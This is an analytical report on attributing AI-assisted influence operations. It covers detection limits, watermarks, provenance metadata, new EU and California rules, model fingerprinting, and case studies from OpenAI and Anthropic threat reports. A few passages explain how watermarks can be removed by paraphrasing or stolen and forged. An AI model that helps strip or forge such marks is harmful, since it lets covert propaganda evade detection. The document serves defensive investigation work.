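Several theorems limit what any detector can guarantee. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves an upper bound on the probability that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one. The bound is 1/2 + d − d²/2, where d is the total variation distance between AI text and human text. This distance is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. At d = 0.2, the best possible detector would score at most 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

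The limit is severe only if d is small, and it applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that d grows as a detector sees more independent texts from the same source, unless d is zero for a single text. A watermark also increases d for anyone who has the key. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for detecting AI-sounding prose, or watermarked text that has been rewritten, than for detecting an intact watermark.

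*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the text noticeably worse. It proves that such a watermark is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still good. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that usually preserve quality and that, over many steps, could lead to a wide range of other good texts. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key.

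Both assumptions seem reasonable for political comments, because there are many ways to write a good one. But the theorem is about what a determined attacker can do, and operators as careless as CopyCop's, who left their prompts in published articles, may not bother to remove a watermark they cannot see. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Watermarks will probably catch hurried operators much more often than careful ones.

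Outsiders can also learn enough about some watermarks to forge them, as Jovanović and colleagues showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). Even without forgery, anyone can have a watermarking model translate somebody else's article, and the translation can carry a genuine watermark even though the author never gave the article to an AI.

### Signed provenance records

Image, audio and video files can carry a provenance record, which is signed metadata about how, when and with what tool someone made or edited the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers, software companies and AI companies use it.

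To make a provenance record for a picture, an AI tool calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. The tool puts the hash in a record with details such as its own name, then signs the record with the company's private key. Other software can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key issued this record for this file, and that neither has changed since. It does not show that the picture's caption is true, and the record normally does not say who asked for the picture.

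A provenance record is easy to lose because it is stored as metadata alongside the picture. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the things that strip it. Many platforms also remove metadata when users upload files.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of AI pictures start with a provenance record and 95% of those lose it before an investigator sees them. Only 4% of AI pictures then still have a record. If 0.1% of other pictures also have a record showing AI use, perhaps because a photographer brightened one with an AI tool, finding such a record multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-generated by 40 (the likelihood ratio, 4% divided by 0.1%). Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.96 (96% divided by 99.9%), which barely changes them. A missing record would be much stronger evidence against AI generation if platforms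 preserved metadata.

### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Content already in circulation on 2 August does not need a mark, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt.

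Most large AI companies intend to meet the Act's mandatory duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but the Commission's list did not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Several of the code's provisions matter to investigators:

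- Pictures, audio and video need both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.
- Very short text is exempt, and the duty clearly applies to text of more than 200 tokens. Many social media posts are shorter than that.
- Companies must provide free detectors. They may restrict the ones for text watermarks to verified experts, but these include law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers.
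- On request, a detector must give its result as a signed file with a timestamp and a hash of the tested content. An investigator could later use this to prove what was tested and when.
- Companies may keep logs of their systems' output but don't have to. The code creates no general duty to keep users' prompts.
- The code encourages platforms to preserve metadata but does not oblige them to.

Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview for eligible organisations. Its watermark now covers most current Claude models, though Anthropic warns that six older ones may not mark text reliably if the user changes certain settings. An investigator who finds no Claude watermark cannot rule out other companies' models, which use different keys and sometimes different methods, so a thorough check of a post could mean requesting access to half a dozen detectors.

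California's legislature also delayed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act, from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that providers must now put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and run a free public detection tool. The August rules did not cover text.

A law enacted on 30 September 2026 amended the act with immediate effect, extending its duties to smaller companies by removing a threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). An earlier amendment set provenance duties for large online platforms to begin on 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. If platforms start to detect and display provenance data, investigators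 should find surviving records more often.

These laws will be least effective against the operators who are hardest to find. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, as CopyCop's operators do, controls the software that generates the text and can leave out the watermark. If careful operators move to unmarked models while ordinary users stay with the big companies' models, watermarks could become slightly more common in honest posts than in covert propaganda.

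### Recognising a model by its habits

Investigators can still look for a fingerprint in text that has no watermark. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, published in October 2026, Modarres and colleagues collected 19 models' answers to 799 prompts. In their main test, a program had to identify which of eight models had written an answer, using its layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning. The eight models came from different families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT.

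The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the beginning and end of each answer and removing the formatting, capitals and punctuation, by having another model paraphrase the whole answer, or by doing both.

| Text the program saw | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 81% |
| Beginning, end and surface features removed | 67% |
| Full paraphrase | 72% |
| Full paraphrase, then surface features removed | 56% |
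| The same, but only 50 words of it | 22–27% |
| Random guess | 12.5% |

Paraphrasing removes much less of a model's fingerprint than one might expect. Vocabulary was usually the strongest single clue. But at 50 words, the length most relevant to social media, the program was wrong about three times in four, so it is of little use on a single post.

Accuracy also depends on the type of writing. When trained on other sets of prompts, the program identified the model behind 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote a supplied passage and 39% of those that combined several sources. Known influence operations often use models to rewrite real news, so their text would often be among the hardest to attribute by fingerprint.

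The evidence about other languages is mixed. The program did well above chance when trained and tested in the same language, whether English, Persian or Chinese. But when trained only on English, it identified the model behind 35% of Persian answers and 39% of Chinese ones, and when trained on Persian, it identified only 20% in English. Modarres and colleagues got 45% to 59% with another technique, but it needs all eight models' answers to the same prompt, and investigators rarely know the prompt. They acknowledge findings by La Cava and colleagues (2026) and Greco and colleagues (2026) that identification does not always carry over reliably between languages. Those two studies are probably the better guide for an investigator with a single post in an unfamiliar language.

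The test also guaranteed that the right model was among the eight candidates. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) tried to relax this condition for AI coding agents, which write software and submit changes to shared projects. Ghaleb trained a program on 33,580 changes by five known agents. The program could usually detect when a change came from an agent outside this group, scoring 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Almost all the useful information came from the agents' descriptions of their changes rather than the code.

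Some of these agents work under the accounts of the developers who use them, so recognising the agent shows which tool a developer used but not who the developer is.

### From the model to the operator

The same gap is much wider in influence operations because millions of people may use a popular model. A fingerprint helps less when more of the other suspects also use that model.

Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that actor A ran an operation, and they know that A always uses a certain model. A fingerprinting program says that this model wrote the posts. The program either identifies the right one of eight models 72% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other seven, or never makes a mistake. These are the resulting probabilities that A is responsible:

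| Share of other suspects who use the model | Program right 72% of the time | Program always right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 45% |
| 1% | 79% | 96% |

If the model is popular, A is less than 50% likely to be responsible even with a perfect program, and improving the program makes almost no difference. The investigators would need evidence from another source, such as the AI company's account records.

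A rare model is much more informative. If an operator has modified an open-weight model and nobody else has a copy, its fingerprint could connect new websites to old ones. Investigators would first need text that other evidence had already tied to that model, and they would have to rule out similar models. Modarres and colleagues' program could barely distinguish between versions of a Llama model that differed only slightly in the strength of their extra training.

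## What AI companies can see in their own records

An operator who wants a fluent English post has to tell the model what to write, often in their own language. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives both the instruction and the finished text, while everyone else sees only the post. The company's records can therefore preserve clues that the model removes from public writing.

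AI companies' records are the best test of the claim that nothing replaces the clues investigators lose when AI removes language mistakes. Investigators have learned the name of a user's employer from some of these records, but language mistakes almost never reveal it.

### What the records contain

An AI company can hold a user's prompts, the model's replies, uploaded files, the time of each request, and the phone number, IP address and payment details linked to the account.

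Investigators often cite the language of the prompts and the user's working hours as evidence of an operation's origin. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) reports that the users wrote in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. Neither clue is specific to mainland China, since Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Western Australia share Beijing's time zone.

The script in which users write their prompts can help with attribution. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes users who drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. This is a good reason to doubt the consultancy's story, but weaker evidence of where the users were, since many mainlanders live in Hong Kong.

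A company can't infer much about who a user is from their use of a VPN. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so a student in either country needs a VPN to reach the blocked service, just as a propagandist does.

Billing records could identify a person or a company, but OpenAI's February report cites none in its four covert influence cases. This does not mean the records are useless, because some operators may use free accounts and an AI company may prefer to give payment details only to the authorities.

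The most distinctive evidence is a draft that later appears in public. The draft has to come first, because a user may paste in a text that is already online just to translate it. In one campaign, operators defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. A Russian-speaking user edited an article in ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. In the same campaign, OpenAI found a published text that differed from ChatGPT's version mainly in lacking em-dashes. A search for matches has to allow for small changes like that, and it will fail if an operator rewrites every draft.

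### Six posts from one prompt

"Fish Food" is OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users mostly wrote in Russian. Some of their output appeared on Rybar's own channels, and some on accounts with no declared connection to it.

The main user once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, received 57. OpenAI therefore concluded that the size of the audience probably mattered more than the use of AI.

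Readers would have seen six accounts expressing similar views in different words. Detectors that look for copied text miss this tactic, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis found in their tests on Telegram. The prompt is much better evidence of coordination, because six unconnected people would almost never each publish a different text from the same private batch.

The posts had a common source, but more than one person may have run the six accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material that its models had not generated. The owner of the account with 600,000 followers might be a willing partner who accepted a ready-made tweet.

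The records also contained business plans. The main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, and edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. These documents suggest the user was looking for customers, but they do not show that anybody paid. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

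### A manager's comments in Russian

The "No Bell" investigation began with a tip from Meta and led OpenAI to a ChatGPT user who was writing articles and social media posts about African politics. Some of this material appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in countries including South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola.

The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted instructions in Russian, which they said came from their manager. These included edits and detailed feedback on the articles. Facebook's public information about a few of the Pages listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine, among other places. OpenAI judged that the account likely originated in Russia.

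The manager is a more useful clue than the language. A Russian-speaking enthusiast working alone would have nobody to correct their drafts, so the instructions imply some kind of organisation, but they do not identify which kind. A state agency, a political consultancy or a news company could employ such a manager.

Other clues mainly exposed the deception. Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database. A photograph of "Godsin" matched one of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian networking site. Anyone could have copied that photograph, so it is better evidence that the identity was false than of who invented it. One Page had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated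 supplier. If so, an investigator who traced the Page's early history could identify the wrong people.

### Status reports from a Chinese user

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with much the same structure, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

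OpenAI linked the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement but does not explain how. The user regularly had ChatGPT edit reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. One report claimed that 300 operators worked on such operations in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere.

OpenAI checked some of these claims against public posts. The report on Takaichi said that the operators had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found a small number of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October. Hardly anyone had seen them, and no version of the campaign's video on one YouTube channel had more than four views by 28 November. Because the hashtag was so obscure, few people other than the operators were likely to know about it. Together with the plan from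 mid-October, this is strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the campaign.

The status report could connect the public posts to this ChatGPT account. A watermark or model fingerprint could not have done so, because the posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

The records are also relevant to Meta's August 2023 attribution of Spamouflage, a large Chinese influence operation, to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The ChatGPT user later described a website that "cyber special operations" teams had supposedly built to publish dissidents' personal information, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That exact phrase is the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024.

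This supports Meta's conclusion with new evidence from a different company's private records. It does not confirm the conclusion, because the logo was public and the user could have claimed credit for another team's site. OpenAI's analysts also knew about Meta's attribution when they assessed the user, so their judgement may not be fully independent of it.

A shared target is much weaker evidence of a connection. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other users who asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident the law enforcement user had also discussed. Many separate offices and contractors might want to harass such a prominent critic.

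### Hidden locations and named employers

Users who try to hide may still reveal a lot about themselves. In three Iranian cases, users registered for Claude with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in their conversations, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic tied each user to a different propaganda body: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to Iran's culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users worked on campaign plans, operating manuals and lists of targets. Some documents had an institution's branding in the footer. In the Bina case, Anthropic also used public sources and technical data from the account to link the work to a director-level official.

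A footer alone would be ambiguous, since someone forging an Iranian government document would also want the right branding. A forger would have less reason to describe the same job over many conversations, and public records would probably not support those claims.

Users have a practical reason to be this open. A model can write a better plan for an organisation if it knows what the organisation does and who will read the plan. Someone who hides all of that will often get less useful help, particularly with administrative work.

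These records brought Anthropic much closer to identifying a sponsor than those in the other cases did, because the users worked for state bodies. But Anthropic says each user worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, so some may not have been employees. It also does not establish which official approved each campaign.

### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) described a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

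Some of these reports concerned the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They produced much of its published material themselves and in good faith (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An analyst who studied the style of that material might correctly conclude that Latin Americans had written it and still not know who was in charge.

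The internal reports covered wages, hiring and firing. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, OpenAI inferred that the Russian group probably controlled the centre, rather than just working for it or watching it. This inference is reasonable, because an outside observer might know what the centre published but would rarely decide what its staff earned.

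OpenAI did not name the superior who received the reports, or any Russian agency. The operators asked about Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's Wagner mercenary group, "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. A Politology employee might do that, but so might a rival, a contractor or someone preparing a bid. The summary of Dubrovsky's *"Темная Кларк" Кремля* ("The Kremlin's 'Dark Clark'"), an article for Radio Svoboda, goes further than this evidence allows by attributing the operation to Russia's special services.

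In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that "in this case it helped get them caught".

The Iranian operators also used ChatGPT for internal reports, but mostly to produce content. They had it polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran and write emails offering them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles at about a dozen outlets. An editor might see only a freelance writer with good English, but OpenAI could see the same group of accounts writing under all seven names. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a campaign for hire, but could not identify the company or the client.

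| Case | Main evidence | Level of attribution reached | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | One prompt matched to six X accounts; posts on Rybar's own channels | Cluster, with a link to Rybar | Who ran each account; whether any client paid |
| No Bell | Meta's lead; Page locations; a manager's instructions in Russian | Operator likely in Russia | The manager's organisation and any sponsor |
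| Cyber special operations | A plan and status reports matched to rare public posts | A user associated with Chinese law enforcement | The exact office; who gave the orders |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | Users' descriptions of their jobs; branded documents; public sources | Organisation, in each case a state-aligned body | Who approved the campaigns |
| Dark Clark | Reports to a superior about staff and operations | Russian operators who likely controlled a front organisation | The superior, the agency and the sponsor |
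| Bogus Bylines | Articles and emails for seven invented writers | Cluster of Iranian origin, probably commercial | The company and its client |

### When no company has the records

When operators reveal private information in prompts to a company's model, the company's records can therefore replace lost fingerprints. Little replaces them when operators run an open-weight model privately, because the developer has no records. An operator who rents a server to run the model may still leave billing and connection records with the hosting company, but that company's staff would not necessarily see the prompts.

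Some operators already work this way, including those behind CopyCop. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight language models, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Switching to private models may not remove every record, because one person can still create a record by using a service like ChatGPT. Many people worked on the Chinese operations, and one of them put the status reports into ChatGPT.

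If a company finds no trace of an operation in its records, that is weak evidence that a suspected actor is innocent. Suppose, with invented figures, that actor A uses the company's models in 40% of its operations and everyone else uses them in 30% of theirs. Investigators think there is a 20% chance that A ran a new operation. The company searches its records perfectly and finds no match. That result would occur for 60% of A's operations and 70% of everyone else's, a likelihood ratio of 0.86, so the probability that A is responsible falls only to 18%.

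If A had moved entirely to private models, the ratio would be 100% divided by 70%, or 1.43. Finding no match would then raise the probability to 26%. Investigators therefore need to know which models a suspect currently uses before they can interpret a search that finds no match.

### Work split among several companies

Operators also divide their work among providers. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. In OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), a group from Russia made videos with other companies' AI tools. According to Anthropic, the man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake headlines rotated through 29 Claude accounts and probably sent his image prompts to other companies' models. One company may see the script, another the pictures, and a social media platform the finished post.

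By sharing what they find, companies can recover some of the connections they could not easily make from their own records. In 2025, Anthropic described an influence-for-hire business that had used Claude to run more than 100 social media bots. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that the narratives looked like those of state-affiliated campaigns, but that Anthropic had not confirmed a state's involvement. OpenAI used the published details to link the same actor to "A2Z", an operation it had exposed earlier, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

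Sharing can also make an attribution look stronger than it is, because two companies may announce the same conclusion after partly relying on the same clue. Readers should ask what evidence the second company found that the first did not already have. The manager's instructions in "No Bell" are a good example of such evidence.

### What users say and what they gain by saying it

People do not always tell the truth to a chatbot, and operators who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. The "Dark Clark" operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

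One report claimed that in May 2026 the operators had posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet had reported such an event at one school. The news story is evidence that the event happened, but someone who had only read the story could also have claimed credit for it. A copy of the email in the operators' records, dated before the event, would be much better evidence of their involvement.

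An operator has more to gain from exaggerating the size of an audience than from inventing a colleague's salary in a routine memo. The Chinese user even reported that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments. Investigators can give such unflattering details more weight, although a user who expects the company to read the conversation could plant them too.

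### Selected cases and hidden logs

Companies decide which cases to publish. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026. Anthropic says that its published cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how many investigations either company ran or how often its findings were wrong.

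The published cases probably over-represent careless users, because someone who asks for a plan to smear a politician is relatively easy to recognise, while someone who only asks for translations, small code changes or help with a website looks like an ordinary customer. OpenAI calls such ambiguous requests a "gray zone" and says they make up a meaningful share of threat activity.

Outsiders can check the public evidence in a case. After OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, Fortune (2026) looked at archived copies of the institute's website and found that it had published nothing before October 2025. Reporters can also ask supposed authors whether they wrote the articles published under their names. None of this shows that a ChatGPT account was in Russia, and outsiders cannot inspect the account to settle the institute's dispute with OpenAI.

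Screenshots of prompts would help readers check a company's attribution only a little, because the company chooses and redacts them. A published hash of the full log would reveal later changes, but not whether the log was genuine or complete to begin with. Independent investigators could provide a better check by reading the records under a confidentiality agreement and saying whether the records support the company's conclusion. Until companies allow that, readers have to judge a company's claims by its past accuracy, which is hard to measure, and by how well its account fits the public evidence.

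### The case for publishing and the objections

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they publish cases to help others recognise similar activity. The A2Z link is good evidence for this argument. Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, also calls for transparency and data sharing, since operators work across many services. If companies banned accounts without explanation, journalists and platforms would lose those leads, and the people accused would have no public claim to answer.

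Privacy is the most serious objection to these investigations. A company can find internal reports only if software or staff examine customers' conversations. Many clues that fit an operator also fit a dissident, since both may write in Persian about Iranian politics, connect through a VPN and use a foreign phone number. Any search broad enough to find careful operators will therefore expose some innocent people's conversations to review.

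Customers also have reason to doubt that companies use this access only for security. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked documents that show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. That work was unrelated to influence operations.

AI companies' commercial interests are a reason to read their published reports with caution. A company that announces a takedown also advertises its safeguards, and has less incentive to describe operations it missed. Sometimes it also has a stake in the subject. In its report on the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI described Chinese-origin operators targeting the construction of American data centres, and called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". The findings may well be correct, but OpenAI benefits if readers associate opposition to data centres with China.

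Publishing more evidence would make these claims easier to check, but it would also expose more private text and teach operators what to hide. The "Dark Clark" operators could have written their reports in an ordinary word processor, and other operators who have read about the case now have a reason to do so.

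## How investigators move from the operator to the sponsor

An AI company's records can show what an operator did and sometimes where the operator works, but seldom who wanted the work done. In the "Dark Clark" case, Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) leaves open whether there is a connection to Russian foreign intelligence.

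### What "linked to" can mean

Like "Kremlin-backed", the phrase "linked to" can cover several relations between an operator and a supposed sponsor:

| Relation | What the supposed sponsor does | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Tells the operator to run this operation | A message or contract setting the task; testimony from someone who gave or received the order |
| Paid | Rewards the operator for it | Invoices, transfers or budgets that lead back to the payer |
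| Supervised | Reviews the work and can correct or stop it | Approvals, edits, or progress reports that the sponsor answered |
| Tolerated | Knows about it, could stop it and doesn't | Proof of both the knowledge and the power |
| Sympathetic | Wants the same outcome but has no dealings with the operator | Public statements, which establish no sponsorship |

Funding an operation and directing it can occur separately. A ministry may pay a contractor for "communications" without hearing about the fake accounts, and an official may give orders to an unpaid volunteer. *The Kremlin's New Contractors* (Shekhovtsov, 2025) divides Russia's early political warfare into measures that the state imposed from above and initiatives that came from below. An operator who starts alone may also find a paying client later, so who sponsors an operation can depend on the date.

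Supervision is hard to measure even when investigators know who employs the operators. Anthropic found that at least four people behind one operation aimed at Iranians worked for media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Their files mentioned a committee that approved content. Anthropic thought central tasking was likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

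Payment records can identify the sponsor more specifically. In November 2026 hackers published data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who allegedly designed Storm-1516, an operation that spreads fake news sites and manipulated videos. According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026), the data confirm that a Russian think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed him. In 2022 and 2023 an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent proof of payment for running the fake websites.

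This is good evidence that somebody paid for those websites in those years, but it does not show who chose any particular story or who paid for the campaign's interference in Germany's 2025 election. Linking the payments to the Russian state also depends partly on who Khoroshevsky is. Earlier media reports, not the leaked files, place him in a unit of the GRU.

### Beneficiaries who may not be clients

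When investigators have no evidence of orders or payments, they may fall back on asking whose interests an operation serves. Three of Anthropic's cases show how little this can establish.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind about a thousand fake X accounts, sold access to an election platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform held census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and its operators wrote false dossiers about an opposition politician. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account.

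The prime minister looks like the obvious client, but a company might also inflate a politician's numbers to demonstrate its product to him or to someone else. BBS pursued a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. The platform's fake news site also republished Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without naming them. An analyst who asked who benefited could therefore suspect the Malaysian, Russian and Chinese governments, though the simplest explanation for the copied articles may be that the site needed free material.

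Anthropic knew a lot about the operator in the Bangladesh case, a single person in Gaibandha District who produced false stories in fixed batches. The stories all favoured the Awami League, which lost power after an uprising in 2024, and some also suited Indian interests. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work, and no evidence of a state sponsor. A devoted supporter working unpaid, or someone earning money from the videos, could have written the same stories.

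The Kenyan operator was harder to identify. They had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic judged the operation plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but found no government involvement and could not name the person or organisation responsible.

The best clue to a client in the Kenyan case was that the operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands under a marketing persona. Someone who sells posts to shops probably sells them to politicians too, which makes a paying client more likely than it was in Bangladesh. But the client could be the minister, his party, an energy company or an agency working for any of them.

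In all three cases, the content would look much the same whether the beneficiary had ordered it or had never heard of it, so it barely helps investigators tell which is true. Content may be even less informative when the operator is a business like the French agency, whose sites argued opposite sides of the same story.

### Provincial clients in China and officials in the UAE

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) comes closer to identifying a client. It describes ChatGPT accounts whose users posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI judged that the users likely belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The users also had ChatGPT edit their work reports.

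Such an arrangement would not be unusual. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how China relies on for-profit firms for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. This pattern makes a government client more likely, even before investigators examine the evidence in a given case, but it applies to many companies and so cannot identify a particular contract.

OpenAI names neither the company nor a province, and does not explain how it inferred the clients. Its wording also leaves open whether this campaign was part of the company's usual business. A provincial office might have ordered posts about American electricity prices, or it might equally have bought a general service and let the company choose the topics. The team might also have been practising on American audiences before offering to target them for clients.

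Anthropic made a stronger claim about an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, linking it "with high confidence" to government officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One person ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, published reports under the copied identity of a Swiss organisation, and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions were to leave the UAE out of both speeches.

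The evidence includes a file of standing instructions that named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator also funded the fake accounts and compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Together these are much stronger evidence of a sponsor than a storyline that favours the UAE. A freelance consultant hoping for a contract might also address reports to ministers, but would have less reason to pay for hundreds of accounts first.

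Even in this case, Anthropic expresses confidence only in a link to the UAE. It calls the operation "UAE-directed" and "state-directed", but it publishes no order from an official, doesn't say where the operator's money came from, and could not confirm that the dossiers reached anyone. Anthropic may have better evidence that it has chosen not to publish, but readers cannot tell whether officials ordered the work, paid for it or only received it.

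### Two invoices and a radio station

INPACT, an outside group that investigates Russian influence networks, supplied the lead in the Central African Republic. It obtained invoices for one ChatGPT and one Claude subscription, each costing a little over €20 a month and billed to a block of rental flats in Madrid. INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) explains how two email addresses on the invoices led to Artur Tevosyan, whom INPACT identified as the local coordinator for Politology, the former influence arm of the Wagner Group.

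INPACT shared its findings with both AI companies. OpenAI matched the subscriptions to a group of accounts that had mostly translated and summarised news about the country. Anthropic says INPACT's tip prompted Anthropic's review and that INPACT's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic doesn't name its user, but it describes Politology's media coordinator in Bangui, who is apparently the same man.

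Anthropic's records then showed that the user's daily work included writing scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, forging government documents and drawing up contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Leaked Politology budgets included money for the station. Investigators needed both sources because the invoices identified a customer and the prompts showed what that customer was doing.

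INPACT goes too far when it calls a name on an OpenAI invoice a direct link to Russian intelligence operations against the embassy in Bangui. The name belonged to a Frenchman who had worked at the embassy and whom Politology-affiliated outlets later smeared. Someone involved in the smear may have used it as a joke, but anyone who had read the stories could have done the same.

In *Propaganda Machine*, Peruchon and Layan (2026) analysed 76 leaked documents about the Politology network, including accounts, staff biographies and plans. Citing unnamed European security sources, they report that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) moved from supporting the network to supervising it directly by the end of 2023. They found a financial link to the SVR hard to establish because the network handled part of its budget in cash.

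The documents give better evidence of support than of command. In a draft strategy quoted in iStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026), planners expected "assistance from the SVR" in placing Russian agents in the leadership of a UN mission. They also expected the SVR to stop the Russian defence ministry from obstructing Wagner's fighters. Someone could write this about an ally as easily as about a superior.

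These reports are not independent. INPACT, iStories and Forbidden Stories (Peruchon and Layan's organisation) investigated the same leak together, and Anthropic drew on INPACT's work.

The case also shows how doubt builds up over a series of inferences. In an invented example, an investigator might be 95% sure that Tevosyan ran the account, 90% sure that, if so, he was working for Politology, and 80% sure that, if both are true, the SVR supervised the work. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. On the American intelligence scale, every step is at least "likely" and two are "very likely" or better, but the conclusion about the SVR is only "likely".

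### What the GoLaxy documents add

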